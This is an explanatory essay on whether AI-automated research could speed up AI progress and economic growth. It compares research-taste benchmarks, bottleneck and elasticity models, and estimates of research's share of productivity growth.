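When chips limit the number of experiments, a company can still progress faster by choosing better ones. AI researchers call this skill research taste. *You can't skip exploration* describes it as a sense, developed through experience in a field, of which experiments are likely to be most informative. If a company runs 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from five, doubling its taste would raise that to ten with the same chips.

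The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives taste a central role and defines it to include setting research directions and learning from results. In the model, research effort equals taste multiplied by the rate at which a company completes experiments. A one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. With a λ of 0.5, replacing every median researcher with one that good would be worth as much as having 14 times as many median researchers.

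The forecasters have little evidence for these numbers. One survey they used to check how taste varies among researchers had only 12 responses. They also assume that AI taste can keep rising along the same curve, so that a system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, which no data on people could confirm. On the other hand, the model averages taste across a company's researchers, which probably understates the influence of the best ones, who often decide what everyone else works on.

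In the model, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the research taste of its best human researcher, then surpasses it. Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Progress can still accelerate if taste improves faster than research gets harder. The result is a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last.

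Until recently, these forecasts depended on guesses about how fast AI taste was improving. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it in *TasteVal*, which gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the coding. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

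Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reached scores comparable to the experts' with an estimated 2.3 times less computing time (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, the taste of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Each attempt used a single chip, so the result shows how quickly a model learns from successive experiments, but not how well a thousand copies would share out a thousand chips.

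Using the new rate in the AI Futures Project's model raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent, and brings forward the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on small, easily scored problems, and there are reasons for doubt:

- The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.
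- When the testers hid the scoring method on four problems, the advantage of two models roughly halved, although the sample was too small to be sure.
- The models were worse than the best human experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.
- The test didn't cover deciding which problems are worth solving.

Models did less well at that last skill in a different test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for experts and 50 per cent for random guessing. But the test measures agreement with expert opinion, not whether the proposals would have worked. The researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals.

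Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their results to the self-sustaining loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for later work and calculated that the loop fell below the threshold for sustaining itself. Adding Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate of taste puts the loop above the threshold for most plausible values, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions.

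### Cheaper copies and more capable systems

If researchers were interchangeable, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks and separates AI progress into gains in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and gains in *efficiency*, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

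Neither can replace the other:

- **Efficiency without capability** gives a company more and more copies of a system that can do only some of the work. The remaining tasks fall to a fixed number of people, who eventually hold everything up.
- **Capability without efficiency** spreads the same computing power over more tasks. If the company has 100 people and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more, it can never have more than 1,100 researchers' worth of effort, however many tasks AI learns.

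The software loop therefore accelerates only if the returns to research effort exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above that threshold, and 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability estimate is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, which has recently doubled about every 131 days. If long research tasks become rarer in the way Tadepalli assumes, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

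Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range of plausible values:

| | Efficiency returns above 1 | Efficiency returns below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns above 1 | 49% | 37% |
| Capability returns below 1 | 7% | 7% |

The loop accelerated in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor to support one. The finding that efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 per cent of cases is more reliable. Reports that AI has taken over more research tasks, like Anthropic's 26 per cent, are about capability, which is probably improving fast enough already. A forecaster would learn more about whether progress will accelerate from how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability is falling. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

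The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop the loop even if both conditions held. The objection about Radford also still partly applies, because within each task the model counts a brilliant system the same as a cheap, adequate one. It therefore can't describe an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

### Ideas that more researchers might never reach

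Many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one when the work can be divided among them, as in testing a million compounds. Adding people may not help when a problem needs an insight that none of them could reach alone, such as realising that a whole field is asking the wrong question. In the same way, a hundred people who can each jump 1.5 metres still can't clear a two-metre bar.

*From AGI to ASI* describes a related possibility, the "Abstraction Barrier". AI systems that learn mainly from human work may be unable to go beyond the concepts people already have, in which case more copies wouldn't help. Jaffe and Sherburn found a hint of this when they had an AI classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most tuned or combined known methods, some modified them, and none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the human experts' solutions did either, so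 the lack of new components may be due more to the problems than to the models' limitations.

The comparison with human populations is also less reliable when the quality of researchers matters. Kremer's model gives everyone the same chance of inventing something. That simplification is fairly harmless for people because their abilities vary, so a population ten times as large has roughly ten times as many potential Einsteins. But making ten times as many copies of an average AI researcher doesn't produce any more exceptional ones.

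Copies of a system also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

If the AI is an exceptional researcher, the comparison with population growth understates its effect. No human population has ever produced 200,000 researchers as good as its best 100, but a company could run that many copies of a single AI. Copying an outstanding AI could therefore have a much larger effect than population growth once had. An AI that does average research cheaply could arrive some time before automated research matches that earlier effect.

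## Tasks that remain with people and slow everything else

Even 200,000 copies of an outstanding AI researcher can't speed up a task that only people can do. Such a task may be a small part of a project today, but it can limit how fast the whole project goes once AI does everything else quickly.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes ten months, and people spend one of them on work that AI can't do, such as examining patients. If AI did the other nine months' work instantly, the project would still take a month. Research would be ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI could make it faster still. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

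The law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. Researchers usually have some choice, though. A chemist with unlimited computer simulations may need fewer laboratory tests. The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how far this can go, and it changes the limit:

greatest speed-up = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here h is the share of research spending that initially goes to tasks AI can't do, and σ is the elasticity. The formula follows from Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research. It assumes the money and people released from automated tasks move to the remaining ones.

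| Elasticity | Half of spending on human-only tasks | A tenth of spending on human-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times faster | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 10 times | about 2,150 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is zero. Every elasticity below 1 produces a ceiling, but a ceiling as high as 2,150 would be little reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. To show that bottlenecks will hold research back, a sceptic therefore has to show both that there are tasks AI can't do and that the elasticity is low.

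The tasks that stay with people also take a growing share of the money. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on AI's tasks and half on people's, with an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5. If AI's work becomes 100 times cheaper, the laboratory buys only ten times as much of it relative to people's work. The share of the budget spent on tasks that AI can't do therefore rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

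The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as the cost disease, in the 1960s. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Computers are a good example. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, according to Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

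Automating more tasks lowers people's share of costs because it moves spending from people to machines. That share rises when existing machines get cheaper, so the overall change depends on which happens faster.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how fast machines have taken over work. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far businesses had automated each one at different dates. By this measure, American businesses had automated about a third of their tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent by 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

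In the model, a business switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference in annual improvement at 3.6 percentage points or more. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then.

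These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum difference between machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti called this step the "weak link" in a January draft.

They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, based on studies of how easily businesses substitute capital for labour. With a value that low, even unlimited amounts of some kinds of work add little to output. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, and unlimited free software would raise output by about 1 per cent. If AI did all cognitive work, which earns about a third of national income, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by only 19 per cent.

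The 19 per cent is too low as a long-run estimate because it excludes anything that people who used to do cognitive work would produce in other jobs. If all of them moved to the remaining jobs and were equally productive there, output would rise by nearly 80 per cent. Not every accountant would make a good electrician, so the true figure is probably between the two.

### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model that includes the ideas feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this automation speeds up both production and research. The difficulty exponent β is 3, the usual estimate for the American economy. They run the model at two speeds:

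| | Machines improve as in American business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft. People often quote two others from the January draft, which put output 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the 4 per cent to illustrate how little economists expect from AI. The 19 per cent is out of date, and the March summary doesn't repeat the 4 per cent. Later slides by Charles Jones (2026), for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show a gain of 15 per cent instead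 of the March draft's 13, and fast-case growth of 13 per cent a year instead of nearly 10.

The drafts differ more about the very long run. In the January draft, the feedback in the slower case was strong enough for growth to keep accelerating. In the March draft its strength was 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, a strength of 0.95 means growth eventually settles at 19 per cent a year, while 0.90 would mean 9 per cent. Nobody can measure the feedback that precisely, so the model is of little use for predicting where growth will end up.

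The slow start depends less on assumptions about the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried three: that machines eventually do all of them, that people always keep 3 per cent, and that people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower case, income follows almost the same path for 75 years under all three.

The model automates research and ordinary work at the same pace, so it can't show whether automating research matters more. Its research sector buys ordinary output, so a laboratory becomes automated only as fast as the rest of the economy. If AI took over research decades before nursing and wiring, the feedback loop could run faster than in these simulations.

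### Automating more research tasks or doing them better

Benjamin Jones's model covers only research and separates two kinds of AI progress. AI can take over more of the tasks people do now, or it can get better at the tasks machines already do. In the main examples, machines do half of all research tasks and receive a third of the spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

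| What AI achieves | Speed of research compared with today |
|---|---|
| Infinitely good at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 times |
| Infinitely good at all the tasks machines already do | 2.25 times |
| Takes over every human task, but is no better than today's machines | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely good, and takes over a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely good, and takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

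The 1.44 is there because many research machines are microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, which cleverer software doesn't replace.

Jones concludes that taking over more tasks usually matters more than doing a few brilliantly. For research to go ten times faster, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however good it is. If it takes over 60 per cent, it has to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, but at 80 per cent it only has to be ten times as productive. A data centre full of geniuses would therefore not make research ten times faster in any field where people still had to do most of their present tasks.

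Some evidence supports the elasticity of 0.5. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was roughly 0.5. But they measured how well members of a research team make up for each other's weaknesses, which may be a poor guide to how well AI can make up for a shortage of people. With an elasticity of zero, the 225 in the last row would be 15.

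Jones adds that bottlenecks can slow research within each field, and that the fields where research is still slow can then hold back the whole economy. For example, speeding up solar cell research tenfold does little for people with dementia.

The model also leaves out the loop in which new ideas pay for more researchers, because it holds the research budget fixed and calculates how much progress each dollar buys. Its figure of 2.25 for full automation is an immediate gain, while the main argument for automating research is about what happens after that. However, most of the gains in the table would shrink over time as ideas got harder to find.

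### What earlier automation did for research

Machines already do some research tasks millions of times better than people. The economist Jones points out that a computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand. Economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. Telescopes and spectrometers improved on human senses by a similar margin. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, solved one important part of drug design without greatly speeding up the rest.

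The same pattern holds for the whole economy. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (the blog Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones on the inventions of the past 150 years, from electric light to the internet. Many of them automated parts of research, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

Automating research may still have helped, since ideas were getting harder to find throughout the period, and Charles Jones allows that growth might have slowed without these inventions. Machines have also never taken over nearly every task. In a paper with the same title as the talk, Jones points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI can make those decisions too, past experience is a much weaker guide.

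If AI speeds up thinking of ideas more than it speeds up testing them, testing may become the bottleneck, and laboratories will build up a backlog of untested hypotheses. Discovery can still speed up as the backlog grows, because a laboratory that tests the best ten of 100 ideas will probably learn more than one that has only ten ideas and tests them all.

### Clinical trials and other slow experiments

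A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, no matter how quickly the drug was designed. Suppose a new medicine takes four years to design and six to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six, making the process only about 1.7 times as fast.

AI could produce more medicines without shortening trials, by choosing better drugs to test. If better choices raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines, though each would still take six years to test. AI might also find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that predicts survival and so allows a shorter trial. Researchers would first need long trials to confirm that the sign was reliable.

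Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By Benjamin Jones's estimates, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over at least half of what biologists do, and much of that is laboratory work.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), who quote Amodei's prediction in *AI in Science*, expect scientists' judgement to stay important for at least a decade. They divide research into choosing questions, having ideas, designing experiments and testing, and warn that a bottleneck at any stage lowers the productivity of the whole process. But their formula implies a weaker bottleneck than they warn of, because it multiplies the productivity of the four stages. Under the formula, if scientists became 100 times as productive at having ideas, research would be 100 times as productive even if testing never improved.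 This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the stages, which is hard to believe for medicine.

The objection is weaker in fields that need few experiments. Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because thinking is nearly all of the work. AI has already advanced very quickly in mathematics. Experiments in AI research depend mainly on chips rather than patients, so the main physical bottleneck there is computing power.

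### Automation that outruns its bottlenecks

These ceilings all depend on the list of human tasks staying the same. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Each newly automated task raises the ceiling, because people who used to do it can move to the tasks that remain.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of how fast is fast enough. Suppose machines can supply as much of the automated work as anybody wants, and the number of people and their skills stay the same. For the ceiling on output to rise by 30 per cent a year, AI has to take over this much of the remaining human work every year:

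| Elasticity | Share of remaining human tasks automated each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 12% |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, growth would only be steady even if automation were about ten times as fast as the 1.7 per cent a year they estimate for the past. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or take over all of them.

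Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year raises the ceiling on output at a steady rate, while automating a constant number raises it faster each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, cutting people's share of tasks from 50 to 49 per cent raises the ceiling by about 3 per cent, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent raises it 2.7-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu show a similar pattern in a simulation where full automation raises output 100-fold. The harder it is to replace one task with another, the later most of that growth arrives. An economy could therefore automate most of its work without much visible acceleration and still be close to a very large acceleration.

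Erdil and Besiroglu call slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. This argument depends on machines being able to do those tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at half a per cent a year.

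Other critics doubt that the past pace of automation is relevant. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) argues that AI systems, unlike earlier machines, can now transfer what they learn from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show this. The blog predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It adds that the elasticity will stop mattering once the scarce inputs are no longer human. That last claim goes too far, because a shortage of energy limits output just as a shortage of electricians does. But an economy can spend its output on building power stations, whereas it can't quickly produce more adults.

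The best evidence on whether automation is fast enough would be a yearly measure of the share of research tasks that still need people. Anthropic's figures measure the share of the company's completed R&D work done by people, which fell by a quarter in five months. That would seem fast enough if the share of necessary tasks had fallen as quickly, but people's share of completed work can fall even when they still have to do everything they did before. This could happen if AI doubled the amount of code the company wrote.

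Research budgets would give clearer evidence of whether human tasks are holding research back. Pay accounts for about two-thirds of American R&D spending. If AI keeps getting cheaper and human tasks are a bottleneck, that share should rise. If automation is overcoming the bottleneck, the share should fall and keep falling, although a temporary rush to buy chips would also lower it for a year or two.

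Experiments could measure the elasticity. Benjamin Jones suggests giving research teams more or less help with particular tasks and recording how much the final result changes. Tests of AI already divide research finely enough to do this. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded pieces, of which the best AI system completed 21 per cent in 2025. Such tests normally produce an average score, which can be misleading when the elasticity is low, because an AI that gets 90 per cent of the steps right may be of little use if the other 10 per cent include the step that determines whether the result is true.

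In laboratory sciences, researchers could record each year how long a typical hypothesis waits to be tested. If AI and robots are taking over the testing too, that wait should shorten even as scientists think of more hypotheses.

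## Research's small share of wages and what it leaves out

Even if AI removed every bottleneck in research, it would speed up only a small part of the economy. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs, largely because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. But pay is a poor measure of what research is worth, which weakens this argument against automated research.

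### Erdil and Barnett's accounting

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour worked, known as labour productivity, rose by about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett's figures divide that growth roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital for each hour of work | 0.95 |
| Private research | 0.2 |
| Public research | 0.2 |
| Other productivity gains, such as better management | 0.4 |
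| Remainder, mainly a more skilled workforce | 0.15 |

Research therefore accounts for half of the growth in total factor productivity (0.4 of 0.8 points) but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

Spending seems to follow the same pattern. Capital contributed about five times as much to growth as private research did, and Americans invest about five times as much in capital, roughly $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion for private research.

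Erdil and Barnett also put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at 0.6, and think the figure for research is probably about a fifth of that, or 0.12. The data of Bloom and colleagues imply about 0.3 for research, still only half the figure for labour, and that assumes research causes all productivity growth, which Erdil and Barnett call unsupported.

The economist Diego Comin also found a small role for research. In *R&D: A Small Contribution to Productivity Growth*, he inferred the value of innovations from how much companies are willing to spend on them, and concluded that research adds less than 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth.

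### What employers don't pay for

An employer has no reason to pay a worker more than the worker adds to the employer's income. For a forklift driver, that added income is most of what the work is worth. An engineer who designs a better gearbox also helps the rivals who copy it, the customers who would have paid more for it, and the later engineers who build on it. The employer earns nothing from most of these benefits, so the engineer's pay doesn't reflect them.

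The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of technological advances since 1948. He counted productivity growth in general as technological advance, so companies that do formal research may keep a larger share of what they create. But the share would have to be many times larger for pay to be a good measure of research's value.

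Pay can also exaggerate what research is worth. A company that makes gearboxes slightly more cheaply than its rivals may take over the market and make large profits, although customers save very little. Several laboratories may also duplicate each other's work by racing to make the same discovery.

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones and the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers avoid adding up all these gains and losses by looking at the whole economy. Suppose Americans stopped all research for a year, then carried on exactly where they left off. They would save the cost of research, 2.7 per cent of a year's income. But they would reach every later level of income a year late, so they would be 1.8 per cent poorer in every future year. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, that loss equals losing 36 per cent of a year's income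 today. Each dollar of research therefore brings $13.30 of benefits.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, with no delay | $13.30 |
| The benefits take 10 years to arrive | $8.10 |
| The benefits take 20 years to arrive | $4.90 |
| New ideas also require new machines, whose cost counts too | $4.00–5.30 |
| Official statistics miss 0.65 points of growth a year, partly from better products | $18.10 |

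Jones and Summers consider about $5 a conservative estimate. These figures are averages for all research. An extra dollar may achieve less, because it may fund work that duplicates other research or makes discoveries that somebody would soon have made anyway. Their estimates for an extra dollar range from $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones.

The $13.30 estimate depends on research causing all growth, which Erdil and Barnett deny. On their numbers, research adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth instead of 1.8, and the same method gives about $3 of benefits for each dollar spent, or $1.80 if the benefits take ten years to arrive. Research costs little enough that even a small contribution to growth can justify it.

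### Public research

Erdil and Barnett take their figure for public research from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised 2025). Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major change since the Second World War in research funding for five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health, and looked for changes in business productivity over the following 15 years. They tried to exclude funding decisions made in response to economic conditions.

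When extra funding for civilian research raised the total stock of government research by 1 per cent, productivity rose by about 0.2 per cent, though the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the gain came from schools, universities and roads that state and local governments built after the research funding rose. Without these, the gain was about 0.11 per cent, so public research alone had nearly as large an effect as Erdil and Barnett assume for *all* research.

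Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that civilian public research returns 140 to 210 per cent a year, meaning that each dollar added to the stock of research raises annual output by $1.40 to $2.10. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the US government's productivity data, had assumed a return of just 10 per cent from benefits to others in its *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012). It chose a low figure because much public research has no commercial purpose, and it thought a few extraordinary successes, such as the internet, accounted for most of the gains. Both estimates are positive, but the gap between them shows how little economists know about the size of the benefit.

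The revised paper attributes at least a fifth of postwar business productivity growth to public civilian research. Erdil and Barnett used the 2023 version's figure of a quarter, but the revision barely changes their total.

### Why Charles Jones gives research a larger role

American income per person has grown 2 percent a year, and Charles Jones credits ideas with half of that growth. Erdil and Barnett's figure is a fifth. Most of the gap arises because the two calculations count different things as contributions of research.

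Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.2 points for private research comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and covers only the benefits that other companies get. The bureau explains in *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* that the total effect also includes what companies gain from their own research. Another of its data series, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, implies that this direct gain added about 0.13 points a year between 1987 and 2024. Erdil and Barnett count this gain under capital.

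This omission also undermines their comparison with spending. Companies decide how much to spend on research based on what they will gain themselves, while the 0.2 points measure what everyone else gains. The two five-to-one ratios therefore match by coincidence.

The 0.2-point estimate also depends partly on the bureau's assumption that private research yields a 30 per cent annual return to other companies. The bureau multiplies this return by the growth in the stock of research, so if the true return were 60 per cent, the contribution would be 0.4 points.

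A larger difference concerns machines. Suppose a better design raises a factory's output by 1 per cent, and the owner spends some of the extra income on machines, which raise output by another half a per cent. The standard accounting credits that half a per cent to capital. Jones credits it to ideas, since the owner wouldn't have bought the machines without the better design. Adjusting Erdil and Barnett's figure for both differences brings it close to Jones's:

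| What counts as research's contribution | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett's total | 0.4 |
| Adding what companies gain from their own research | 0.5 |
| Adding the machines that follow from these gains | 0.8 |
| Jones's estimate for ideas | 1.0 |

The last 0.2 points are harder to assign. Jones's figure is what remains after subtracting the other sources of growth, so it includes improvements made outside laboratories and probably overstates formal research's contribution.

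Jones's treatment of machines is better for working out what automated research would do, because a more productive economy would normally buy more machines. But an economy with more workers would normally buy more machines too, so this correction does little to change the ranking of research and ordinary labour.

### What each added researcher is worth

With Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.6, doubling ordinary labour multiplies output by 2^0.6, a rise of 52 per cent. With the usual λ/β of 0.32, doubling research eventually multiplies output by 2^0.32, a rise of 25 per cent. Doubling ordinary labour therefore raises output about twice as much as doubling research.

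Doubling ordinary labour would raise output by 52 per cent, and doubling research labour would raise it by 25 per cent. But measured by pay, doubling ordinary labour takes 20 times as much work. The amount of work needed to double research would raise output by only 2.6 per cent (52 divided by 20) if it went into ordinary labour. A dollar of research work therefore raises output roughly ten times as much as a dollar of ordinary work, or more than three times as much even with Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.12.

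These ratios compare pay, not numbers of people. If researchers earn twice the average wage, there are 40 ordinary workers for each researcher, and adding one researcher is worth about as much as adding 20 ordinary workers.

Two complications roughly cancel out. The 25 per cent figure applies if laboratories double their equipment as well as their staff. Pay is about two-thirds of research spending, so doubling the staff alone might raise output by only 16 per cent. But if research is 3 per cent of the economy, researchers' pay is about 2 per cent, and the country spends 30 times as much on labour overall as on researchers, not 20 times. The advantage per dollar of pay is then about nine times.

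The estimate of λ/β matters more. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) gets 0.38 by dividing productivity growth of 1.61 per cent a year by growth in research effort of 4.2 per cent a year. That would raise the gain from doubling research to 30 per cent. However, Erdil and Barnett complain that this method attributes all productivity growth to research.

### How scale and delay change the comparison

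Research has the advantage per worker partly because there are so few researchers. As AI adds more of them, each one contributes less. The table compares putting all new AI labour into ordinary jobs with putting all of it into research, with everything else held fixed:

| AI labour added | Output if it all does ordinary work | Output if it all does research (elasticity 0.32) | Output if it all does research (elasticity 0.12) |
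|---|---|---|---|
| As much as today's research labour | up 3% | up 25% | up 9% |
| As much as all of today's labour | up 52% | up 165% | up 44% |
| 100 times all of today's labour | 16 times today's | 11 times today's | 2.5 times today's |

With the higher elasticity, research is the better use of AI labour until that labour reaches nearly 30 times today's human workforce. With the lower one, ordinary work becomes the better use at about three-quarters of the human workforce. The table leaves out feedback loops, in which extra output or better software leads to more AI.

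Once there is far more AI labour than human labour, eventual output is highest when AI labour is divided between research and ordinary work in proportion to their elasticities. Research would get about 35 per cent if its elasticity is 0.32, and 17 per cent if it is 0.12. On either estimate most AI labour would do ordinary work, which supports Erdil and Barnett. But research would get three to seven times its present share of about 5 per cent. Companies are unlikely to choose that division without public money, because they would keep little of the benefit.

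The benefits of research also take longer to arrive. Suppose productivity is growing by 1 per cent a year when the amount of research doubles for good, with a λ of 1. Output is then higher than it would otherwise have been by:

- 1 per cent after one year
- 8 per cent after ten years
- 13 per cent after 20 years
- 21 per cent after 50 years

The same labour in ordinary jobs would raise output by 3 per cent almost immediately, so the gains from research would overtake those from ordinary work after a little over three years. Jones and Summers think most business research takes three to six years to reach its full effect in the market, so in practice the wait would be longer. A forecaster interested only in the next five years could therefore reasonably pay more attention to ordinary work.

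The effect of longer delays depends on how heavily people discount the future. At 5 per cent a year, a 20-year wait removes nearly two-thirds of the value of research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses a rate of 0.2 per cent when it estimates the social returns to research. At that rate, a 50-year wait removes about 10 per cent.

### Learning by doing

Erdil and Barnett accept that research could be worth more than spending on it suggests. They still doubt that it explains most productivity growth, because productivity varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. One is learning by doing, in which people discover improvements through practice. Broad automation would speed this up without any formal research.

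Suppose a factory's cost per gearbox falls by 20 per cent each time its total past production doubles. If it has made 10,000 gearboxes and makes 1,000 a year, the next fall will take ten years, or one year if AI workers raise production to 10,000 a year. An economy enlarged by automation would also have more to invest. Erdil and Barnett think that, through effects like these, broad automation could make growth at least ten times as fast as today's.

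Practice can only partly replace research. The factory must make another 20,000 gearboxes to get its second cost reduction and another 40,000 to get its third, so progress slows unless production keeps growing or somebody designs a new gearbox. Jones and Summers point out that the best-known examples of learning by doing, such as aircraft manufacturing, began only after somebody had paid to design the product and build the factory.

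They also describe an exception, a Swedish ironworks at Horndal where productivity rose with no apparent investment. If half of all growth required no investment, their most cautious estimate of a $4 return on each dollar spent on research and new machines would fall to $2, which is still more than the amount spent.

Some of this dispute is about what counts as research. A machinist who finds a better way to cut gears has produced an idea, even if the company reports no R&D. But an AI that worked only in laboratories wouldn't make the machinist's discovery, so a comparison between automating research and automating ordinary jobs should count this kind of progress under ordinary jobs.

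Erdil and Barnett add that ordinary work supports formal research too, because somebody has to build the laboratories and equipment. They expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing this supporting work, even after it can do all of a researcher's job. School and road building followed increases in public research funding, which is some evidence that research and construction go together, but it doesn't show that construction matters more than having more researchers.

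### Health, military power and the speed of change

National output is a poor measure of some of what people most want from research. If a new drug gives a retired teacher ten more healthy years, output includes the price of the drug but not the value of those extra years. Jones and Summers cite a later study by Nordhaus that valued a life at $3 million in 1990 prices. At that value, the annual gains from longer lives were larger than the growth in consumption of goods and services.

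About 30 per cent of American research spending goes to health. If the value of good health makes up a quarter of a broader measure of income and grows by 2 per cent a year, the benefit of research under Jones and Summers' formula rises from $13.30 per dollar spent to about $18. Research is only part of the reason people live longer, since somebody also has to nurse patients and lay water pipes. AI that did this work cheaply could save many lives with treatments that already exist. Research matters most for diseases such as dementia, which extra nursing can't cure.

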